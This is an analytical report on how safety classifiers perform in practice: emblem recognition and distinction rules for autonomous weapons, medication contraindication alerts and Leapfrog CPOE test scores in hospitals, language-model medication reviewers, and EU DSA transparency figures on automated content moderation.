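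The presumption of civilian status rules out an attack by default, but only if somebody doubts that the target is military. According to reports about Minab, the record classified the school as military, so people who trusted it had no reason to apply the presumption. The law also sets no numerical threshold for doubt. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and works to protect victims of war, argues that no formula can replace human judgement about the circumstances of an attack.

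The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) deals with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. This would generally exclude Galliott and Scholz's weapon, because a person chooses its target. But the paper also holds that a technical safeguard does not by itself satisfy an attacker's duty to take all feasible precautions. A commander who could check recent images of a building would still have to do so, even if the missile could recognise a red cross.

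The ICRC doubts that software in weapons that choose their own targets can recognise everyone it must spare. A white flag means surrender in some countries but only a wish to negotiate in others. A soldier putting down a rifle may be hard to distinguish in sensor data from one about to raise it. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects their users cannot understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, in places without civilians and within limits on time and area. Because these rules combine a short list of permitted targets with a zone, safety would depend much less on recognising civilians.

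Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics of autonomous weapons demand more than the law requires. The *principle of distinction*, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, applies to attacks and not to weapons in general, so a weapon that might mistake a bulldozer for a tank can be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful near a building site. Soldiers must signal surrender clearly, and Wood thinks machines can recognise common signs such as raised hands. The legal standard also depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker, so a pilot is not required to notice a wounded soldier whom infantry in the trench would see.

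Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside. The attacker can use a bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. In the example, the target is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. Critics would say that the drone breaches the principle of distinction because it singles out civilians, while the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre, that a bomb cannot distinguish between people, and that the drone kills fewer civilians.

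The example is a good argument for comparing a classifier with the alternative. A drone with a high miss rate may still save lives if the alternative is a bomb. But the comparison works only because the attacker knows roughly how many civilians the drone will mistake for soldiers, and nobody could estimate that without a tested error rate for similar buildings. The ICRC would also ask whether another feasible weapon would let a person cancel the attack and spare more civilians. If so, the law may require the attacker to use that weapon.

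Wood and the ICRC are closer on cases of doubt. Wood argues that in civil wars, where fighters often wear no uniform, the law often requires attackers to hold fire until a person does something hostile. A machine that holds fire by default would treat someone with a mobile phone as a civilian, even though that person might be directing mortar fire, so it would spare some lawful targets. Wood thinks software can often detect when the doubt has gone, for instance when someone aims a weapon at friendly troops. The ICRC thinks this judgement depends too much on context to leave to a machine.

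### Emblems that machines can read

If weapons cannot reliably detect a painted cross, protected places could send out a signal instead. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of doing this, including radio-frequency identification (RFID), in which a small tag responds to a radio signal by sending a stored code.

| Marking or signal | Approximate range | Main weaknesses |
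|---|---|---|
| Painted or printed symbol | 100 metres | Software may miss it or see one that isn't there |
| Infrared signal | 100 metres | Other sources of heat interfere |
| RFID tag | Metres to kilometres | Other tags interfere |
| Radar signal | 1–100 kilometres | Walls and bad conditions weaken it |

Range matters because weapons move fast. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers the last 100 metres in 0.4 seconds, which leaves almost no time to turn away. Hinck and colleagues estimate that a radar signal could allow up to 30 seconds.

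Hinck and colleagues suggest that a hospital should constantly transmit its position and a secret code by radar. An approaching missile would look up both in a database, then exchange signals with an RFID tag at the hospital, and turn away once the tag had answered. These steps would make the emblem hard to fake, but each adds a way for the system to fail. If the radar message, the database check and the tag each worked 95% of the time, independently, all three would work only 86% of the time. Jamming or a power cut could stop several at once. Hinck and colleagues also suggest that a person could decide unclear cases, but this requires a working connection to the missile.

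Another option, which would suit people on the move, is to put an RFID tag on every portable weapon and have autonomous systems treat anyone without a tag as protected. Civilians would then need no emblem, and if a tag broke, the system would spare a soldier rather than endanger a nurse. But every country would have to tag its weapons, including those already in use, and soldiers would have a strong reason to remove the tags. A soldier surrendering with a tagged rifle would still look like a target, so Hinck and colleagues suggest training software to recognise surrender from movement.

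According to ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organisation's *digital emblem* would mark the computers and networks of hospitals and humanitarian organisations to protect them from cyberattacks. It would not protect them from missiles. SecurityWeek reports that the emblem could form part of a website's name or internet address, but that countries would first have to agree on it and write it into the law of war. Technology companies have begun to support the idea, and ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) describes an industry pledge and a new network to speed up its introduction.

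Very little is known about how well military software recognises existing protective emblems. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that developers train targeting software mainly to detect threats, and that protected emblems seem to be missing from the training data or treated as background. Aid convoys can also resemble military ones, since both use armoured vehicles and radios. According to the article, the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* calls for a pass-or-fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present.

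Neither that article nor the proposals by Galliott and Scholz and by Devitt and colleagues give a measured recognition rate for emblems in the field. A useful test would include small, dirty and partly hidden emblems, seen at night and through the sensors that weapons carry. Hinck and colleagues show why small emblems matter with a photograph of two British armoured vehicles of the same type. One belongs to engineers and the other to medics, and only small emblems distinguish them.

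## What do medical contraindication checks show?

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks whether the drug could harm that patient. The order goes ahead unless the software issues a warning, which the doctor can usually override. The safeguard therefore consists of both the software classifier and the doctor. It fails if the software misses the danger or the doctor dismisses a correct warning.

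### How software checks an order

When a doctor enters a drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and frequency, the software compares them with the patient's record, using rules from a commercial drug database. Basic checks look for a recorded allergy to the drug, a clash with or duplication of another drug the patient takes, and a dangerous dose or route. Advanced checks use more of the record. For example, a patient with poor kidney function may need a smaller dose, so the software has to look up a blood test. It should also warn against some sedatives for patients over 65, and against certain beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, for patients with asthma.

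A contraindication check can fail even when its rules are right, because the patient's record may be wrong. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, note that drug databases can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date in the record.

Poor records also cause false alarms. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the software sometimes warned about giving two blood thinners together when the doctor was replacing one with the other. Doctors also overrode 99 warnings that the painkiller acetaminophen exactly matched a recorded allergy. Only ten of these were for an allergy to acetaminophen alone. The others were for allergies to combined products, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, where the other ingredient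 may have caused the reaction.

A *warning* lets the doctor continue, sometimes after giving a reason, while a *hard stop* blocks the order. A false alarm takes a few seconds to dismiss if it is a warning, but it can delay treatment if it is a hard stop.

### Dangerous orders for invented patients

The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that publishes hospital safety ratings, runs the most widely used test of these systems in the United States. Its *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) describes how the test of computerised physician order entry (CPOE) works. Staff enter 9 to 13 invented patients into the hospital's own system, with ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. A doctor or other prescriber who regularly orders drugs there then enters the test orders and records how the system responds. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health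 Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died.

The score measures recall, the percentage of dangerous orders that the system flags or blocks, excluding orders for drugs that the hospital's system doesn't offer. A coloured notice beside the order counts as much as a pop-up, so the doctor might not notice an error that the system is credited with catching. Warnings that go only to a pharmacist don't count, although the pharmacist might stop the drug.

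The test provides much less information about false alarms. It includes some control orders that should trigger no warnings, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report warnings on too many of them. It also includes "nuisance orders", pairs of drugs whose interaction is too minor to deserve a warning, but these did not count towards the overall score (Bates, Newark and colleagues, 2019, *Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records*). A hospital could therefore improve its score by warning about nearly everything.

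### Scores since 2008

In the first results, from 214 hospitals that took the Leapfrog test between June 2008 and January 2010, the hospitals' systems missed half of the routine errors and a third of the potentially fatal ones, according to InformationWeek's *CPOE Systems Fail Leapfrog Test*. Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE systems prevent some medication errors, but miss nearly 40%* reports that in 2015 systems missed 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones.

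Classen and colleagues analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals. The table shows the average percentage of dangerous orders that the systems caught.

| Type of check | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Allergy (basic) | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Diagnosis (advanced) | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Software is good at matching a drug against a list of allergies but bad at connecting a drug with an illness. The trend is less certain than it looks in the table, because only 157 hospitals took the test in 2009, compared with 1,812 in 2018. The test is also voluntary, and Classen and colleagues suspect that the hospitals that take it are more interested in safety than the rest. If so, the national average would be lower than the average for the hospitals tested.

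The 65.6% for 2018 is a mean score, but other sources use the figure differently. Leapfrog Group's *JAMA Paper Using Leapfrog Data Finds 33% of Medication Errors are Missed* (2020) calls it a median. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* gives it as the share of hospitals that met Leapfrog's standard. That share was in fact almost the same, at 65%, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Report Exposes Problems With Hospital Medication Errors*. The similarity isn't very surprising. To meet the standard, a system had to catch at least 60% of the dangerous orders. If scores followed a bell curve with the mean and spread that Classen and colleagues found, about 64% of hospitals would have reached that mark. (They also had to enter at least 85% of their drug orders by computer.)

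By autumn 2024, about 88% of hospitals met the standard, up from 65%. Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) still sets the pass mark at 60%, so a hospital can meet the standard while missing four in ten dangerous orders. Co and colleagues put recent overall scores at about 75%.

### One database in many hospitals

Most of the misses seem to come from how hospitals set up the software. Co and colleagues ran a version of the 2018 test on Medi-Span, a widely used drug database, with every warning switched on, and compared the results with those of hospitals that used the same database. The examples in the table come from Leapfrog's instructions and practice test.

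| Check | Example of a dangerous order | Medi-Span, fully switched on | Hospitals using it, 2018 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | A drug on the patient's allergy list | 100% | 96.6% |
| Route | The sedative hydroxyzine into a vein | 50% | 95.3% |
| Daily dose | Phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, at 1,000 mg a day | 100% | 80.4% |
| Interaction | The antidepressant citalopram with metoclopramide, for nausea | 100% | 78.0% |
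| Duplication | Two similar sedatives, clonazepam and lorazepam | 100% | 75.0% |
| Diagnosis | Certain beta-blockers for a patient with asthma | 100% | 36.1% |
| Age | The sedative diazepam for a patient over 65 | 100% | 22% |
| All checks in the comparison | | 94% | 65.7% |

Medi-Span caught every potentially fatal order, while the hospitals caught 81.2% on average. Hospitals can turn off whole groups of warnings. They can also set how severe an interaction must be, or how far a dose must exceed the recommended maximum, before a warning appears.

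The 94% is not a realistic target, because Co and colleagues didn't measure how many false alarms the full version would raise on real orders. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span. But identical software performs very differently from one hospital to another. In the 2024 test, 17 hospitals in one group used the same records software and drug database but scored between 69% and 93%. In another group of 16, scores ranged from 26% to 89%.

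### Did hospitals configure their systems for the test?

Hospitals respond to their test results. Holmgren and Bates (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, studied 1,183 hospitals that took the test in both 2017 and 2018. In 2017, Leapfrog gave its top rating to scores of 50% or more. Hospitals just below and just above that cutoff probably differed little except in their rating, so any difference in their later improvement probably came from the rating. Those just below improved by 8.4 percentage points more than those just above, with an uncertainty interval from 0.1 to 16.8. The effect was statistically clear only for basic checks, which are probably easier to switch on within a year.

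A hospital would find it hard to add warnings for the test orders alone, because Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different test and reveals only some of the orders its system got wrong. Making the whole system more sensitive would be easier. Holmgren and Bates found no sign of extra nuisance warnings at hospitals just below the cutoff. But Co, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *The tradeoffs between safety and alert fatigue*, found that hospitals that warned about nuisance orders scored about three percentage points higher overall, so some high scores may come partly from excessive warnings.

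The same study suggests that the 1,599 hospitals it covered did not deal with the deadliest errors first. Between 2017 and 2018, the average miss rate fell from 41.9% to 33.8% for all dangerous orders and from 21.2% to 17.0% for potentially fatal ones. Both rates fell by about a fifth, even though Leapfrog tells each hospital which potentially fatal orders its system missed.

The rise in scores was therefore partly a response to the test. A warning that a hospital switches on to improve its rating can still protect real patients if doctors heed it.

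### Test scores and real injuries

The main evidence that better scores mean fewer injuries comes from a study of 1,000 adult admissions to five community hospitals between 2008 and 2010. Researchers counted the preventable drug injuries at each hospital and compared the rate with the hospital's Leapfrog score. The rate was 43% lower for every five-point increase in the score, or about four fewer injuries per 100 admissions. The uncertainty interval for the 43% figure ran from 12% to 63%.

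The estimate is too large to extrapolate far. If it held over a 20-point increase, preventable injuries would fall by 89% (1 − 0.57^4). The study included only five hospitals, so other differences between them, such as staffing or the kinds of patients they treat, could explain much of the pattern. The relationship was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included errors that could have injured a patient but didn't.

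*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient safety research, found moderately strong evidence that computerised ordering with drug checks reduces medication errors, but only weak evidence that it prevents injuries.

### Overridden warnings

Doctors override most of the warnings they see. In the Boston intensive care units, they overrode 88.5% of 24,231 warnings between July 2016 and April 2017. They overrode 92% of warnings about drug interactions, 97% of those about doses, and 97% of those about kidney function, but only 2% of those about drugs unsuitable for older patients.

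Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overridden warnings and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. When a patient received the drug after an inappropriate override, a possible or definite injury followed in 16.5% of cases, compared with 2.7% after an appropriate one. These figures are limited evidence of harm because the drug was only a possible cause of 52 of the 56 injuries, and most of the injuries were abnormal heart tracings.

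The Boston figures allow a rough estimate of how many dangerous orders the software and doctors stop together. If the reviewed overrides were typical, doctors would accept 115 out of 1,000 warnings and override 885, 722 of them rightly and 163 wrongly. Even if every warning they accepted was correct, they would have followed only 115 of 278 correct warnings, or 41%. If the software flags 66% of dangerous orders, as the average hospital's did in 2018, the software and the doctor together would stop about 27%. The real figure could be much higher, because the reviewers looked only at certain kinds of warning and doctors may take more care with the most dangerous orders. Pharmacists and nurses also catch some errors later.

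Other studies found a higher share of inappropriate overrides. Becker's Hospital Review summarises research at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 73% of warnings. About 60% of those overrides were appropriate, but for warnings about kidney function only 2.2% were. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* covered two million orders and found that 53% of overrides were appropriate, ranging from 12% for kidney function warnings to 92% for allergy warnings.

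In the Boston intensive care units, by contrast, most overrides of kidney warnings were appropriate. The hospital had replaced its own software with a commercial system in May 2015, and the number of warnings had risen about fivefold. The old software's kidney warnings were tailored to be as specific as possible. In the new system, half of the overridden kidney warnings concerned electrolytes such as potassium chloride, which the old software did not flag. The researchers considered these warnings clinically insignificant.

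*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to dismiss warnings without considering them after seeing too many false alarms. Axelsson had the same worry about people who monitor computers for break-ins. It means that a false alarm in a hospital can cause staff to miss a dangerous order later. Lowering the software's threshold may therefore flag more dangerous orders but lead the hospital to stop fewer of them.

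### Ranking warnings and blocking orders

Doctors seem to comply with more warnings when the warnings are ranked by severity. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One displayed all its warnings in the same way. The other blocked prescriptions with the most severe interactions, required doctors to respond to warnings about the next group, and showed a simple notice for the rest. Doctors at the second hospital complied with all of the most severe warnings, because they had no choice, while doctors at the first complied with 34%. Doctors at both hospitals could override warnings about the middle group, and they complied with 29% at the second hospital and 10% at the first. This difference suggests that ranking made doctors take ordinary warnings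 more seriously, though the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV* also found moderately strong evidence that improved or better-targeted warnings reduce errors and injuries. There is less evidence on whether simply cutting the number of warnings makes the remaining ones more effective.

A randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals compared a near-hard stop, a warning that was very difficult to override, with the usual warning. Both warnings concerned the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Among the 1,981 clinicians in the trial, those who received the near-hard stop gave up the order in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% for those who received the usual warning. Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board ended the trial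 after six months because the near-hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, though none was harmed as a result.

The near-hard stop appeared 194 times, and clinicians gave up 111 of those orders. With the usual practice, they would have given up about 26, so the stop prevented about 85 orders for the combination. It also delayed treatment for four patients. The stop did more good than harm if each delay did less harm, on average, than about 21 of the prevented orders would have done. The trial doesn't show whether that was the case, because most patients who take both drugs don't bleed seriously, and a delayed blood thinner can lead to a dangerous clot.

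Hospitals can prevent some errors without a warning. Vincristine, a cancer drug, can kill if someone injects it into the fluid around the spine. Co and colleagues describe hospitals whose ordering system offers only injection or infusion into a vein, so a doctor cannot select the fatal route. Blocking dangerous routes by default may be why hospitals did better on them than Medi-Span itself. This would not work for most drug interactions, since a combination that endangers one patient may be the best treatment for another.

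### Language models as medication checkers

A language model can read doctors' notes as well as coded lists, so it might recognise dangers and exceptions that fixed rules miss. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties*. They wrote 40 patient cases containing 91 prescribing errors and compared pharmacists working alone, a language model with access to reference documents, and pharmacists using the model. Pharmacists with the model did best, but caught only 61% of the errors, and 43% of the problems they flagged were false alarms. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were about 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone.

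Results on real patient records were more encouraging. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a language model review the records of 277 patients in England. About three quarters of the patients had a problem with their medication. The model recognised that something was wrong for every one of these patients, but with a sample this small, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.8%. It raised false alarms for 17% of the other patients. At that rate, if only one patient in 20 had a problem, about three quarters of the model's alarms would be false, which could bring back alert fatigue.

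The same model was much worse at working out what to do. It both identified every problem and proposed the right response for only 47% of patients. Most failures came from misjudging the patient's circumstances, such as applying a standard guideline where it didn't fit, rather than from a lack of knowledge about drugs.

This comparison between vetoing a treatment and recommending one is unusually direct because the model and the patients were the same. The model did better at vetoing, but that was also the easier task. It has to find only one problem to recognise that something is wrong, while to make a complete recommendation it has to find every problem and choose the right response to each.

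Both studies used models that are old by late 2026, so current ones may make fewer errors. Co and colleagues expect AI checkers to vary between hospitals even more than rule-based ones do, because patient records differ and small changes in the data can alter a model's performance over time. They recommend testing AI checkers in each hospital at least once a year, much as Leapfrog tests existing systems. Running both kinds of checker on the same orders would also show which misses more harmful ones, but the test would need enough harmless orders to measure false alarms too.

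## What does content moderation show about such classifiers at scale?

Social media platforms run some of the largest constraint classifiers in use. The default is to act, which here means leaving a post up unless software or a person decides that it breaks the platform's rules. A miss is a rule-breaking post that stays up, and a false alarm is a harmless post that the platform removes. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish figures on these decisions. The figures cover hundreds of millions of cases, but they give far more information about false alarms than about misses.

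### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of automated check. Rate limits cap how fast an account can act, which stops many bots regardless of what they post. Matching software compares each upload with files, links and texts that Meta has already judged to break its rules, and usually removes identical or nearly identical copies. This software can't recognise new violations, so AI models estimate how likely each remaining post is to break a rule.

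Suppose a hypothetical model removes any post that scores above 95%, sends posts between 60% and 95% to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest alone. The upper threshold determines how many harmless posts are removed without human review. The lower one determines how many harmful posts stay up unchecked, and reducing that threshold requires more reviewers. Facebook can also *demote* a doubtful post by showing it to fewer people, which makes a mistake in either direction less serious. Reviewers get the most severe, fastest-spreading and most likely violations first. Users can report posts that the software left up, and people whose posts are removed can appeal.

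The share of removals that software makes alone depends on the kind of harm. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and similar items in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The automatic share was 99% for spam but 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Software can easily match copies of the same advert, but it is harder to tell whether "I'll kill you" is a threat or a joke between friends.

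Before Meta switches on a new classifier, it runs the classifier on live posts without letting it act, while people check what it would have done. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes a similar review of a test sample to confirm that the software is precise enough. If such a sample contains only flagged posts, it can measure precision but not recall.

### Ranking posts and removing them

The same platforms use goal classifiers to predict which posts will hold each user's attention and choose what to show next. The company earns money by showing adverts alongside these posts. When this ranking system picks a dull video, the user swipes it away within seconds and the system can adjust its next choice. But nobody may ever report a harmful post that the moderation software missed.

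Ranking can also make a miss much worse. Suppose 100 posts break the rules. The platform removes 99 of them after 100 views each but misses the last one, which gets a million views. Recall is 99%, yet the missed post accounts for 99% of the views that rule-breaking posts received. Platforms therefore also estimate *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts.

### What 97.6% precision means at TikTok

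The first transparency reports in a common EU format cover the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that their categories match those of a public database where platforms must log each moderation decision, so outsiders can compare the reports with the database.

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in those six months. Its software handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, which makes about 105 million automatic removals. Social Media Today quotes TikTok's statement that 97.6% of the automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The other 2.4% amounts to about 2.5 million wrong removals, or nearly 14,000 a day. These have to be found through appeals, among about 40 times as many correct removals.

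This is still far more precise than the eagle camera in California, and an individual user will seldom notice the errors. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives the share of uploaded videos that TikTok removes worldwide as about 0.5%. At 97.6% precision, only about one upload in 8,000 would be wrongly removed. But in the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, which is twice the 2.4% error rate implied by its European figure. The two figures cover different places and periods, and the European one leaves out removals by people, but the gap is a reason not to apply the 2.4% everywhere.

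The volume of removals is also hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them automatically. Much of the increase may come from comments, which the later total includes for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU by the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

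### What the published recall figures measure

The DSA requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argued that the law should be read as requiring precision and recall, because accuracy is uninformative when violations are rare. Facebook's figures for late 2025 were 100% accuracy and 52% recall. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a classifier with Facebook's precision and recall makes about 500 mistakes in a million posts. Its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%, even though it misses nearly half of the violations.

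Counting removals and appeals can't replace these measurements. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, gives the example of Meta's actions against nudity, which roughly doubled in late 2024 to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Users may have posted more nudity, the software may have become better at finding it, or it may have started removing more harmless pictures. To separate these explanations, people have to judge samples of posts, including some that the platform left up. Davy, a former data scientist on a company's safety team, argues that platforms already make estimates from such samples for their own use.

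The new reports do include recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight platforms with 630 million entries in the public database. The table shows six of the platforms. Its last two columns both count the actions that each platform took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, so they should be equal.

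| Platform | Stated precision | Stated recall | Actions in report | Actions in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 20.9 million | none |
| YouTube, without adverts | 86.4% | 0.15% | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |

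TikTok's reported recall of 93.8% is exactly the share of violating content that its software handled without human review. The figure therefore probably measures how much of the content TikTok caught was caught by software, and leaves out violating content that nobody caught. If so, TikTok could have missed half of all harmful posts and still reported 93.8%.

TikTok's stated accuracy of 91.8% supports the same conclusion, because it is lower than both precision and recall. This is possible only if the calculation included almost none of the harmless posts that the software rightly left alone, which would have pushed accuracy close to 100%. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* had given an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of the year. The fall to 91.8% is more likely due to a new definition than to worse software.

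YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% is hard to believe. If software took most of the 30 million actions in YouTube's report, that recall would imply billions of violating items in half a year. YouTube also reported a recall of 99.96% for adverts. Trujillo and colleagues do not explain how each platform calculated its figure. A company that searches hard for its own misses will report a lower recall than one that counts only what it caught, so the table can't be used to rank the platforms.

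The mismatch between platforms' reports and their database entries is another reason for caution. YouTube reported about 175 times as many actions as it entered in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. TikTok submitted nothing to the database on 36 days of the half-year.

### Why appeal reversals are not error rates

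Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users choose whether to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. Facebook's European figures for the first half of 2025 show how much that choice matters.

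| Reason for removal | Items removed | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

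Appeals over cybersecurity removals succeeded eight times as often as appeals over hateful conduct, yet Facebook reversed the same share of removals in both categories. For all reasons together, if every removal that nobody appealed was correct, about 3.3% were wrong. If those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 35% were. The truth could lie anywhere between, or even outside this range, since reviewers can also decide an appeal wrongly. (Some appeals concern removals from an earlier period, so the percentages are approximate.)

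The ease of appealing affects the figures too, since a platform could lower its number of reversals simply by making appeals harder. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

Users who appeal a platform's decision to leave a post up are claiming that moderation missed a violation. Facebook received 1.9 million such appeals about ordinary posts and comments in the same half-year, and removed the content in about 10% of cases. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, disagreed with platforms far more often. According to its *Transparency Report*, in the year to March 2026 its staff reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech,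 and judged that 1,006 of the posts, or 70%, broke the platform's own rules.

These posts were not typical, because more than 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed about content left up came from three campaign groups focused on hate speech, which look for violations and know the rules. Suppose a platform removes 99,000 of 100,000 hateful posts, campaigners dispute 1,000 of its decisions to leave posts up, and the centre finds that 700 of those disputed posts were hateful. The centre would find the same 70% if the platform had removed only 10,000 of the hateful posts, although recall would then be 10% instead of 99%.

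Appeals Centre Europe also made 7,378 decisions in users' favour because the platform had not supplied the content, mostly in disputes about suspended accounts. The 70% rightly excludes these default decisions, but those cases might differ from the ones the centre could review. The 70% still means that at least 1,006 posts stayed up after a complaint although independent reviewers thought they broke the rules. Platforms can ignore the centre's decisions, and in the campaign groups' cases the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

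### Smaller languages, dialects and new slang

Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate" for each EU language, the percentage of automatic actions that it later reversed. For Facebook in the first half of 2025, the rate was 5.9% in Slovenian, 6.3% in Irish, 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. It was not consistently higher in smaller languages. But the rate depends on how often people appeal as well as how often the software is wrong. Meta also warns that some errors are never reversed and that it sometimes reverses actions that were not errors.

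A platform can also have a low overturn rate while missing many harmful posts. A platform with no working classifier for a language would make few wrongful removals in that language but leave up nearly all the harmful posts. Slovak had an overturn rate of 9.8%, about half the German rate. Yet Appeals Centre Europe sided with the Slovak group digiQ in 84% of the group's reviewed disputes, most of which concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or never assessed. The disputes weren't a random sample and involved several platforms, so they don't give a miss rate for Slovak, but they are a reason to doubt that its low overturn rate reflects good moderation.

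Comparing languages across platforms is mostly impossible. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead of language, and X covered only seven of the 24 official languages.

Classifiers can raise more false alarms for some dialects of a language than for others. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels in the training data already had this bias, so a classifier could reproduce them perfectly and still be unfair. Commercial systems have changed a great deal since then, and the European reports do not break errors down by dialect.

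Slang changes faster than languages or dialects. Users write "unalive" for "kill" because they expect software to react to the ordinary word, and hate groups invent code words for the same reason. Each new term creates a deliberate distribution shift, because people choose terms that the classifier will miss. Even a properly measured recall figure, averaged over six months, could hide a slur that the classifier missed for several weeks.

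### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would act on milder violations only after a user reported them. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, he also said the filters would "require much higher confidence" before removing anything. The stated reason was false alarms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* estimated that, excluding large-scale spam, one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

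Using different thresholds for different harms is consistent with the cost formula. A missed insult does less damage than a missed terrorist video, so the confidence threshold for removing insults should be higher. Whether Meta chose the right thresholds depends on how much harm the extra misses do, and Meta hasn't published that.

Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75%. The digital-rights organisation SMEX objected that the reduction came partly from looking for fewer violations. The objection is reasonable, because a platform that removes half as many posts with the same precision also makes half as many mistaken removals.

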